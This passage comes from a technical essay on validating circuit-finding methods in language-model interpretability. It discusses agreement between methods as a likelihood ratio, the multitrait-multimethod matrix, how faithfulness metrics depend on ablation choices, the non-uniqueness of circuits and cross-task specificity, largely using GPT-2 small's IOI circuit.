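When a circuit can include MLP blocks as well as heads, two methods can also agree because both favor the same type of component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the components that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks. If two methods each picked 20 of those 26 at random, they would share about 15, a Jaccard index of about 0.6.

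Thresholds also affect agreement. A researcher who always keeps the top 10% of components will get a circuit of that size for any task, including one the model cannot do. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. If two methods each return 100 of 144 heads at random, their expected overlap gives a Jaccard index of 0.53. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* keeps chance overlap to about one head by setting each list's size near the square root of the number of heads, which would be 12 in GPT-2 small. This makes lists from different models easier to compare, but two lists can still match because of hubs, depth or norms.

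Finally, researchers may adjust a method until it recovers the circuit they already know. They can choose among kinds of ablation, corrupted prompts, scores and thresholds, and they usually check these choices against the IOI circuit. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a task-blind method, each of which returns a different random 26 of the 40 generally important heads, and all 26 published heads are among those 40. There is about an even chance that at least one version recovers 20 or more of the published heads, which gives it a Jaccard index above 0.6 with the published circuit. The researcher could report only that version without being dishonest, since dropping versions that miss known heads looks like ordinary debugging.

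### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

How much agreement should change one's mind depends on how likely it was under each explanation. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{detection}\mid\text{agreement})}{P(\text{task-blindness}\mid\text{agreement})} = \frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{detection})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{task-blindness})} \times \frac{P(\text{detection})}{P(\text{task-blindness})} .$$

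The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Agreement supports detection over task-blindness only if this ratio is above 1, and only in proportion to its size.

Suppose two methods each pick 26 heads and share at least 17 of them. Suppose also that methods that detect the circuit would overlap this much 90% of the time. Random lists would do so about once in a billion tries, so the result favours detection over chance by roughly 900 million to one. But two task-blind methods that draw from the same pool of 40 heads would do so 61% of the time, so the result favours detection over task-blindness by only 1.5 to one. If these two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, detection should now have a probability of about 60%. A tiny p-value against random lists can therefore come with almost no evidence that the methods detect the circuit rather than ignore the task.

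The ratio can even fall below 1. If one sound method finds all 26 heads of the IOI circuit and another sound method misses the eight backup heads, their Jaccard index is 18/26, or 0.69. Two task-blind methods that always return the same fixed list have an index of 1, so perfect agreement would be more likely from them than from the sound pair.

Results on another task can change the ratio far more than a closer match on IOI can. Two lists of 26 heads from a pool of 40 must share at least 12, so if one method's IOI circuit and the other's circuit for a different task shared only six, the methods could not both be drawing from that pool.

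### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to establish what their tests measured. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two requirements. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. For example, a test of social intelligence lacks discriminant validity if it correlates as strongly with tests of general mental ability as with other tests of social intelligence.

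Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores reflect both. One of their examples comes from a 1937 study of rats, which measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. The correlations were:

| | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Thirst, box | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The wheel barely distinguished a hungry rat from a thirsty one. Hunger and thirst in the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with a repeat of itself (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). Thirst in the wheel even correlated slightly more with hunger in the box than with thirst in the box. The 0.48 correlation for hunger between these two very different devices is therefore not enough to show that they measured the same drive.

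Campbell and Fiske proposed exposing such cases by measuring several traits by several methods and reporting every correlation in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They complained that published studies usually reported only fragments of it. One common fragment was the correlation between two methods measuring a single trait, which they considered "uninterpretable in isolation from the total matrix". The usual comparison of circuit-finding methods on IOI has the same form.

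Campbell and Fiske also had data that resemble the tuning of a method. Three teammates and the assessment staff rated each of 124 clinical psychology students, who also rated themselves. The staff saw the other ratings before making their own. Staff and teammates generally agreed most. For assertiveness, their ratings correlated at 0.71, while the teammates' ratings and the self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. Seeing the teammates' ratings may have raised the staff's agreement with them, though Campbell and Fiske note other possible reasons, such as both groups judging from outside. They gave most weight to the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings because those were independent.

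### The matrix with circuits as traits

To apply the matrix to circuit-finding, one replaces traits with tasks and correlations with overlaps. Let $J(A_i, B_j)$ be the Jaccard index between the circuit that method A returns for task $i$ and the one that method B returns for task $j$. For every pair of different tasks $i$ and $j$, three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria become

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(A_i, B_i) &> J_{\text{chance}},\\
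J(A_i, B_i) &> J(A_i, B_j) \ \text{ and } \ J(A_j, B_i),\\
J(A_i, B_i) &> J(A_i, A_j) \ \text{ and } \ J(B_i, B_j).
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is convergent validity, the only one of the three that a comparison on one task can check. The middle line requires the methods to agree more about the same task than about different tasks. The bottom line is stricter. It requires different methods' circuits for the same task to agree more than one method's circuits for different tasks, even though the latter share all of that method's biases. Campbell and Fiske add the criterion that the overall pattern should be the same across methods. If method A's circuit for IOI is closer to its circuit for one task than to its circuit for another, the same should be true of method B's circuits. Checking this takes at least three tasks.

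The following invented figures show how much a single value can hide. Methods A and B each return 26 of 144 heads for IOI and for the greater-than task, in which the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start. Here is a pair that discriminates:

| | A, IOI | A, greater-than | B, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, greater-than | 0.18 | | |
| B, IOI | **0.49** | 0.11 | |
| B, greater-than | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

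And here is a task-blind pair, drawing from a common pool of 40 heads:

| | A, IOI | A, greater-than | B, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, greater-than | 0.53 | | |
| B, IOI | **0.49** | 0.49 | |
| B, greater-than | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The two methods' agreement on IOI, in bold, is 0.49 in both tables, which corresponds to 17 shared heads. In the discriminating pair, the methods agree at 0.49 and 0.44 when applied to the same task but at only 0.11 and 0.13 when applied to different tasks. In the task-blind pair, agreement is almost the same whether the tasks match or differ. Readers of a paper that reported only the bold figure could not tell which pair it came from.

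Li and Subramani provide part of a real matrix. They compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal passed backwards from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The strictest inequality therefore fails, because an EAP-IG circuit resembles EAP-IG's circuit for another task more than it resembles RelP's circuit for the same task. Checking the middle inequality would require the overlap between one method's circuit for one task and the other method's circuit for another. Li and Subramani also found by ablation that whole-component circuits are barely specific to their tasks.

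Failing the strictest inequality was also common in psychology, and Campbell and Fiske did not consider it disqualifying. They gave more weight to comparisons between different methods, because one method's biases cannot produce the result in those comparisons unless the other method shares them. Many statistical models for these matrices have been developed since 1959, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that they often fail to converge and that researchers disagree about how to specify them. It proposes an approach that keeps the logic of the original comparisons.

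The same check has already given troubling results for AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One measure from a bias benchmark correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The study concerns test scores rather than circuits, but it too shows that two measures with the same label can agree for reasons unrelated to that label.

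A matrix can show that a method separates IOI from the other tasks in the table, but not from every task. Campbell and Fiske stress that results can't be dependably generalised beyond the traits tested. They also expect related traits to correlate, so they recommend including at least two that should be independent. This matters for circuits because a model may really use the same heads for two tasks, and a sound method should then return similar circuits. Low agreement between methods may mean that both are poor, that one is measuring something else, or that the trait is not a single thing. In the last case, the model would have no single circuit for the task.

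### The case for trusting agreement

Scientists have good reasons to value agreement between methods. Wimsatt (1981) notes in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* that if each of $m$ methods is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, then all of them are wrong with probability $p^m$. Three methods that each err 20% of the time are all wrong only 0.8% of the time. Adding even a mediocre method therefore makes an agreed result more reliable.

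Part of this argument carries over to circuits. Edge attribution patching can misjudge a component because it treats a nonlinear relationship as linear, while the projection kernel ignores layer normalisation and MLPs. There is little reason to expect these faults to affect the same heads, so a head near the top of both lists is probably not there because of a bad gradient estimate or a quirk of the weights that never matters when the model runs.

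The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but using different techniques does not guarantee this. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of independence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, knowing the result of one does not help predict the result of the other. Their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if they are conditionally independent.

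Suppose each method selects a head with probability 0.6 if it belongs to the circuit for T and 0.3 if it does not. Selection by one method then doubles the odds that the head belongs. If the methods are conditionally independent, selection by both multiplies the odds by 0.36/0.09, or four. But suppose instead that whatever makes one method wrongly select a head always makes the other select it too, so that both select a head outside the circuit 30% of the time. Suppose also that the methods tend to miss different members of the circuit, so that both select a true member only 30% of the time. Selection by both then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.3, or 1, and is no evidence that the head belongs, although learning of only one method's selection would still double the odds. Stegenga and Menon show that ontically independent evidence can support a hypothesis less when combined than when taken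 singly.

Agreement between methods has misled scientists before. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with both light and electron microscopes in cells prepared in several ways, and one researcher also reported it in living bacteria. Biochemists purified it and tried to work out its function. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts, partly because of new ways of fixing the cells.

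Wimsatt's own example concerns group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Biologists with differing sympathies had built twelve mathematical models, nearly all of which implied that group selection should rarely matter. Michael Wade then found a strong effect in experiments with flour beetles. He went back to the models and found that each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which counted against group selection. Wimsatt describes this as a failure of discriminant validity, citing Campbell and Fiske.

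In circuit-finding, two task-blind methods may agree without either being in error. The 40 heads in the example are important to the model, and both methods correctly pick out heads that matter. The robustness argument therefore supports the claim that these heads matter in general, but it adds little support for the claim that they form the circuit for indirect objects.

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, offers a better guide to which further evidence would help. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen particles jiggling in water and first supposed that the motion was peculiar to the species he was studying. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled that out. Brown then tried powdered minerals, and these moved too, so the cause could not be a vital force. The experiments shared most of their set-up, so a fault in one could easily have affected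 the others. They were still informative because each ruled out an explanation that earlier results had left open. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly recommend interventions that can distinguish between competing accounts of a component.

If a third method agreed with the first two on the IOI circuit, the result would be less likely to come from errors peculiar to one technique. But this would be little evidence against the possibility that all three methods pick out generally important heads, because they would agree in that case too. Running the original two methods on a second task would test that possibility directly, provided that the model performs the second task in a different way.

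## What faithfulness measures and what it leaves open

Overlap compares two lists of components, and computing it doesn't involve running either circuit. To measure faithfulness, researchers do run the circuit: they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's task performance survives. Hanna and colleagues normalise the result as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

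where $m$ is the circuit's task score, and $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose a model has an average logit difference of 3.5 on clean IOI prompts and 0.5 on corrupted ones. A circuit that reaches 2.9 has a faithfulness of 2.4/3, or 0.8. One that reaches 4.1 has a faithfulness of 1.2, because it favours the right name more strongly than the model does. One at −0.1 slightly favours the wrong name and has a faithfulness of −0.2.

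A score of 1.2 is no better than 0.8, since both circuits miss the model's behaviour by the same amount. Overshoot can arise when a circuit leaves out components that suppress the correct answer, such as the negative name movers, and it can be large. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The score moved towards 1 as the researchers added more components to the circuit.

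The corrupted prompts set the zero point. If they swap the two names, the whole model favours the other name about as strongly, so $b'$ is about −3.5. A circuit that favours neither name has $m = 0$ and scores (0 + 3.5)/7, or 0.5. The same circuit would score about 0 if the corrupted prompts used a third name and the whole model then favoured neither of the original two.

### Completeness, minimality and necessity

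Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit, of which faithfulness is only the first. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of circuit $C$ with everything else ablated, and $F(M)$ that of the whole model. They call $C$ faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. It is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit, so that removing the same parts from the circuit and from the model does the same damage. It is minimal if every component $v$ in it makes a real difference in some setting, which means that for some set $K$ of the circuit's other components,

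$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Necessity is the share of performance lost when one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. It corresponds to the extreme of the completeness test where $K$ is the whole circuit, and faithfulness corresponds to the extreme where $K$ is empty. Completeness also covers every case in between.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model with two identical, parallel chains of components, either of which can do the task alone. Suppose the first chain consists of components a and b, the second of c and d, and a fifth component, e, does nothing.

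| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| a, c | 0 | 1 | No | No |
| a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| a, b, c, d, e | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |

The circuit of a and b is perfectly faithful, yet the model would perform just as well without it. A list of the IOI name movers that omits their backups has a similar fault. Ablating the circuit of a and c breaks both chains, but that circuit can't perform the task on its own.

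Faithfulness and necessity each take one measurement, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to check for completeness, so Wang and colleagues checked only a sample. Their greedy search found gaps in the 26-head circuit and gaps about as large in the simpler 13-head version. The 26-head circuit did better on minimality, since every component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total in some setting. That threshold is low, and meeting it shows only that every component has some effect.

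*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the formal versions of all three criteria can give counterintuitive results, partly because of averaging. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 on half the prompts and 7.12 on the other half has the same average as GPT-2 small, 3.56. It would count as perfectly faithful even if it didn't match the model on any prompt.

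### High overlap without faithfulness

A method can recover most of a known circuit and still return an unfaithful one. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from edge attribution patching (EAP) overlapped highly with the reference circuits. But on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a verb form that fits the subject, the EAP circuit remained unfaithful until it contained about 1,000 edges, or 3% of the model's total.

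A circuit can have high overlap with the reference circuit but low faithfulness, because overlap counts every part equally. Suppose a method returns 25 of the 26 heads in a reference circuit, but misses one that all the information passes through. The Jaccard index is 25/26, or 0.96, while faithfulness may be close to zero. Conversely, missing ten heads with tiny effects lowers overlap a good deal but hardly changes faithfulness.

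Measuring a new circuit's overlap with a known one therefore can't replace testing the new circuit's faithfulness. That test isn't simple, because faithfulness is not a fixed property of a circuit.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices that researchers make in every measurement of faithfulness. They decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to put in place of the original activations, and at which token positions. They also decide whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The paper compares seven published studies and finds that no two made the same six choices.

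The faithfulness score of the published IOI circuit depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues obtained 87% by mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit, treating each token position separately. This still lets any head in the circuit pass its output directly to any later one, even along connections missing from the published diagram. When Miller and colleagues also ablated those connections, the typical score rose to about 150%. Ablating edges is the better test of the circuit as drawn, and the circuit fits the model worse under it, since a perfect match would score 100%. Resampling instead of using means lowered the scores, as it did in the retest by Zhang, Geng and colleagues. Ablating at every token position also lowered them.

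The circuit that recalls a named athlete's sport in the larger model Pythia 2.8B is an extreme case. Its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resampling. A model that has lost the relevant information should still be right a third of the time, because there are only three sports to choose from. Resampling removes that information but also inserts activations from another athlete's prompt, which push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

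The faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues obtained much higher figures for the same circuit when they averaged the ratios. On some prompts the ratio reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. De Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, avoided dividing by small numbers by comparing full output distributions. They still found ordinary IOI prompts on which the published circuit and the model behave very differently, and they found the same for a published circuit for completing Python documentation.

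Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights. The program computes what share of the characters so far are "x". To do this, one attention head uses each character's position, which it receives along an edge from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge looks dispensable under resampling, which leaves this information intact, but essential under zero ablation, which deletes it. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms on this model using resampling or an approximation to it, but had scored them against the zero-ablation answer, and all three fell short. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

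The same choice arises for IOI. Zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name next. Mean ablation over sentences with the same structure preserves that information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. When a weight-based method is compared with the IOI circuit, the reference list depends on which ablation was used, but the method's scores don't depend on either.

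### Scoring a method over many circuit sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on the threshold researchers set for including a component. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, instead of picking one threshold. It ablates edges by replacing their activations with those from a corrupted prompt. With every edge ablated, the model behaves as it does on that prompt, so the benchmark's formula matches the one at the start of this section.

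If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges, their two summaries are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures any departure from the model's behaviour, and zero is best. Mueller and colleagues separate the two because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both.

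If faithfulness never exceeds 1, the two carry the same information, since CMD is then 1 − CPR. Only overshoot separates them. Writing $A$ for the area between the curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 1 - \mathrm{CPR} + 2A .$$

Take three invented methods whose circuits have the same faithfulness at every size:

| Faithfulness at every size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
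| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The third method scores best on CPR but ties for worst on CMD. A researcher who wants to know which heads help GPT-2 name the indirect object might prefer CPR, and would not mind a circuit that leaves out the negative name movers. Someone trying to describe everything the model does on these prompts needs CMD.

On average, EAP-IG did best on both measures. The results also support Miller and colleagues' point about matching ablations. Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with corrupted-prompt activations. For IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used corrupted-prompt activations to find the circuit, and 0.28 when it used mean activations.

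Still, a CMD of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks. Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with more than half the model's edges get half the weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 3% of the edges and everything above that would also have a CMD of about 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 3% is roughly 1,000 edges, and researchers hope to find a readable explanation in that range.

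### Different circuits with the same score

A high faithfulness score would identify a circuit if only one circuit could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that made no errors. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 different ways.

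Some of the 85 circuits are others with harmless parts added, so they are not 85 separate mechanisms. Choosing the smallest would remove many of them, but Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a quite different candidate. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 as they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models fit a great many tasks into the same weights, which gives some hope that they have fewer competing explanations.

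Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small. They began with DiscoGP, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Its loss rewards circuits that do the task, contain few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit $R$, they searched again with an added penalty,

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

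where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search favours keeping edge $e$. Reusing an edge from the first circuit therefore costs extra.

For IOI, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges. Without the penalty, two runs from different random starting points produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. Across 20 such runs, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

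The circuits look much more alike when compared by nodes instead of edges. Their Jaccard index for nodes is 64%, partly because each circuit includes about 70% of the model's nodes. Two random sets of that size would have an index of about 54%. If two methods returned these circuits, they could seem to agree well or hardly at all, depending on whether one compared nodes or edges.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure, as the smallest circuit in the paper shows. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Yet 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. With nothing feeding its queries or keys, the head probably attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so it would suppress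 "John" more. This gets the answer right, but not by the route that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact model. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, another LessWrong post, worries more generally that someone free to ablate many parts can choose them so that their effects cancel to give the desired output, in which case pruning has created the circuit.

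Part of the variety in Chen and colleagues' results may therefore reflect a loose criterion. When they used another method, Edge Pruning, to find IOI circuits that only had to give the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%, so the stricter criterion reduced the variety but didn't eliminate it.

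Several different circuits can work equally well, so low overlap between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. High overlap also becomes harder to explain by faithfulness alone, since two sound methods could each find a different good circuit. In the previous section's example, two sound methods had a 90% chance of sharing at least 17 of 26 heads and two task-blind methods had a 61% chance, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the sound methods would agree that closely only 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.33, and agreement becomes evidence that the methods are task-blind. Sound methods would agree closely again if they both favoured large effects or well-connected heads, but that shared preference could produce agreement on any task.

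### Whether a complete circuit is unique

Hanna and colleagues suggest that circuits which are both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. For an idealised network, one can prove this if the circuit is also minimal. Suppose that adding a component never lowers the score, and that a circuit is exactly complete, so that $F(C \setminus K) = F(M \setminus K)$ for every $K$. Then, whichever parts of the circuit remain, adding all the outside components doesn't change the score. Adding only some of them can't change it either, since the result must lie between the score with none and the score with all. So no outside component ever affects the score. If the circuit is also minimal, every component inside it affects the score in some setting. The circuit is therefore exactly the set of components that ever affect the score, and there is only one such set.

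GPT-2 small doesn't meet the first condition, because removing the negative name movers raises the score. Suppose two components outside a complete and minimal circuit always cancel, one adding 1 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 1. Adding both keeps the circuit complete, and it stays minimal because each matters once the other is removed. The circuits with and without the pair therefore both pass every test. They might differ by only two components, but a model with many cancelling groups could have circuits that differ a great deal.

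Chen and colleagues describe their circuits as complete, but they test only whether the circuits are necessary, which is a weaker property. They remove the circuit and check that the remaining edges do the task no better than chance. For the pair above, removing the first circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The few edges the circuits share may be responsible. In the intact model, removing any two edges of the three-edge circuit cut accuracy from 100% to about 31%, while removing any one barely mattered. Any circuit that contains two of those edges could therefore pass the necessity test, whatever its other thousand or so edges are. It is odd that removing a second edge matters so much, because the three edges form a single chain, which removing one edge should already break.

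The three edges also limit the paper's conclusion. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their search found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded only after they split the prompts by whether the indirect object or the subject comes first. The task as researchers usually define it therefore has many circuits, but they may all share a small set of edges.

So the reply holds for strict completeness under idealised conditions, but nobody has shown that any two of these circuits are strictly complete. The 26-head IOI circuit isn't strictly complete either. In practice, researchers select circuits by faithfulness, sometimes also checking necessity, and many circuits can pass both tests.

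Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, state the general point as "Validation is not identification". In an audit of ten interpretability papers, they judged that five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed to connect the two, and that three more did so in part. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had a section on such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has one.

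### One task at a time

All three numbers in the faithfulness formula come from prompts for a single task. The whole model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, but this doesn't show which parts of the model are used for which task. A circuit made up of generally important heads could score 0.9 on both IOI and arithmetic without being specific to either. Completeness, minimality and necessity would not detect this lack of specificity, because they also use prompts for only one task. Detecting it requires measuring cross-task faithfulness, which is the circuit's faithfulness on tasks it was not selected for.

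One can't infer a circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from its faithfulness on the original ones, even for close variants of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges on several versions of IOI. In one set of results, a circuit for two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts, −0.62 on prompts with three people, and 0.29 on prompts from a different domain. Although the circuit was poor even on its own prompts, its score there didn't indicate whether it would do better or worse on each variant.

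## Specificity: scoring a circuit on tasks it was not found for

A circuit is specific if it matters more for its own task than for other tasks. Researchers check this by measuring the circuit's cross-task faithfulness, or by ablating the circuit itself and measuring the damage to another task.

These tests can give opposite answers. Suppose tasks A and B both need component h, A also needs a, and B also needs b. The circuit for A is then h and a. It can't perform B on its own because b is missing, but ablating it breaks B because B needs h. Now suppose A needs only component x, while B can use either x or y. The circuit for A is then x, which can perform B on its own, but ablating it doesn't harm B because y is still there.

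| How A and B are related | Faithfulness of A's circuit on B | Damage to B from ablating A's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both need h | 0 | 1 |
| B can use x or y | 1 | 0 |

Low cross-task faithfulness therefore doesn't show that one could remove the circuit without side effects.

### Running every circuit on every task

Hanna and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. They started with six, but if those six had nothing in common, every circuit would fail on every other task, and there would be no example of a circuit succeeding on a task it was not found for. So they added two variants of the greater-than task and a reversed version of the capital-country task, expecting each to resemble one of the original six.

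| Task | Example | Right answer | Faithfulness if neither answer is favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "…John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | −0.01 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | "she" (the stereotyped answer) | 0.79 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | 0.50 |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | "gems" | 0.25 |
| Capital-country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Albania" | 0.52 |
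| Country-capital | "Albania, whose capital" | "Tirana" | 0.50 |
| Greater-than | A war that began in 1741 and ended in "17" | Above 41 | 0.36 |
| Greater-than, price | A price range from 1741 to "17" | Above 41 | 0.27 |
| Greater-than, sequence | "1629, 1671, 1692, 1741, 17" | Above 41 | 0.45 |

The last column follows from the model's average scores on clean and corrupted prompts. On capital-country, for example, the logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so a circuit with a logit difference of 0 has a faithfulness of 6.72/12.84, or 0.52.

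For each of nine tasks, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They ran every circuit on every task and divided each score by the score of that task's own circuit. A method that returned the same circuit for every task would get a ratio of 1 in every case, because each circuit tested would be identical to the task's own.

In the actual matrix, the three greater-than circuits work well on one another's tasks, and so do the two capital circuits. Most other pairs score near zero, so the circuit passes on almost none of the information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. The main exception is the hypernymy circuit, which scores well on both capital tasks and moderately on subject-verb agreement and gender bias. The methods behind these circuits, activation patching and a version of EAP-IG, therefore return different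 circuits for tasks that the model performs differently, which agreement with the published IOI circuit could not have shown.

### Where overlap stops predicting faithfulness

Measuring overlap takes much less compute than running a circuit, so it would be useful to predict cross-task faithfulness from overlap. Across these tasks, the correlation between overlap and faithfulness is 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Node overlap alone accounts for 74% of the variance in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap doesn't improve the fit.

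Much of that correlation comes from easy cases. Unrelated tasks have low overlap and near-zero faithfulness, while variants of the same task are high on both. These two clusters would produce a high correlation regardless of the results for pairs with intermediate overlap. Overlap fails to predict faithfulness for those pairs. The capital-country and hypernymy circuits have a node Jaccard index of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital-country, but the capital-country circuit has only 0.20 on hypernymy. The price and sequence versions of greater-than overlap only slightly more, at 0.64, yet each circuit works well on the other's task.

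The Jaccard index is the same whichever circuit comes first, so it can't predict a difference between a pair's two cross-task scores. Circuit size explains part of that difference. If a 58-node circuit lies entirely inside a 100-node circuit, their Jaccard index is 0.58. The larger circuit contains every node in the smaller one, which lacks 42 of the larger one's nodes. Hanna and colleagues' hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others, and they think this is why it does fairly well on several tasks. One should therefore compare cross-task scores only between circuits of similar size.

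Hanna and colleagues also computed recall, which allows for circuit size by measuring the share of the tested task's circuit that the other circuit contains. In the example above, recall is 100% in one direction and 58% in the other. It reflected how much the large hypernymy circuit covers, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs, such as hypernymy and greater-than. Like the Jaccard index, it also gives no extra weight to crucial connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP.

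If each circuit only just meets the 0.85 threshold on its own task, the hypernymy circuit's relative score of 0.61 on the capital-country task corresponds to an ordinary faithfulness of 0.52. A circuit that favoured neither country would score the same, as the last column of the table shows. The capital-country circuit's relative score of 0.20 on the hypernymy task corresponds to 0.17, which is below the 0.25 for favouring neither category. So perhaps neither circuit prefers the right answer, on average, on the other's task, although the hypernymy circuit preserves about half of the capital-country signal, a good deal more than the reverse.

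### Measuring the damage to other tasks

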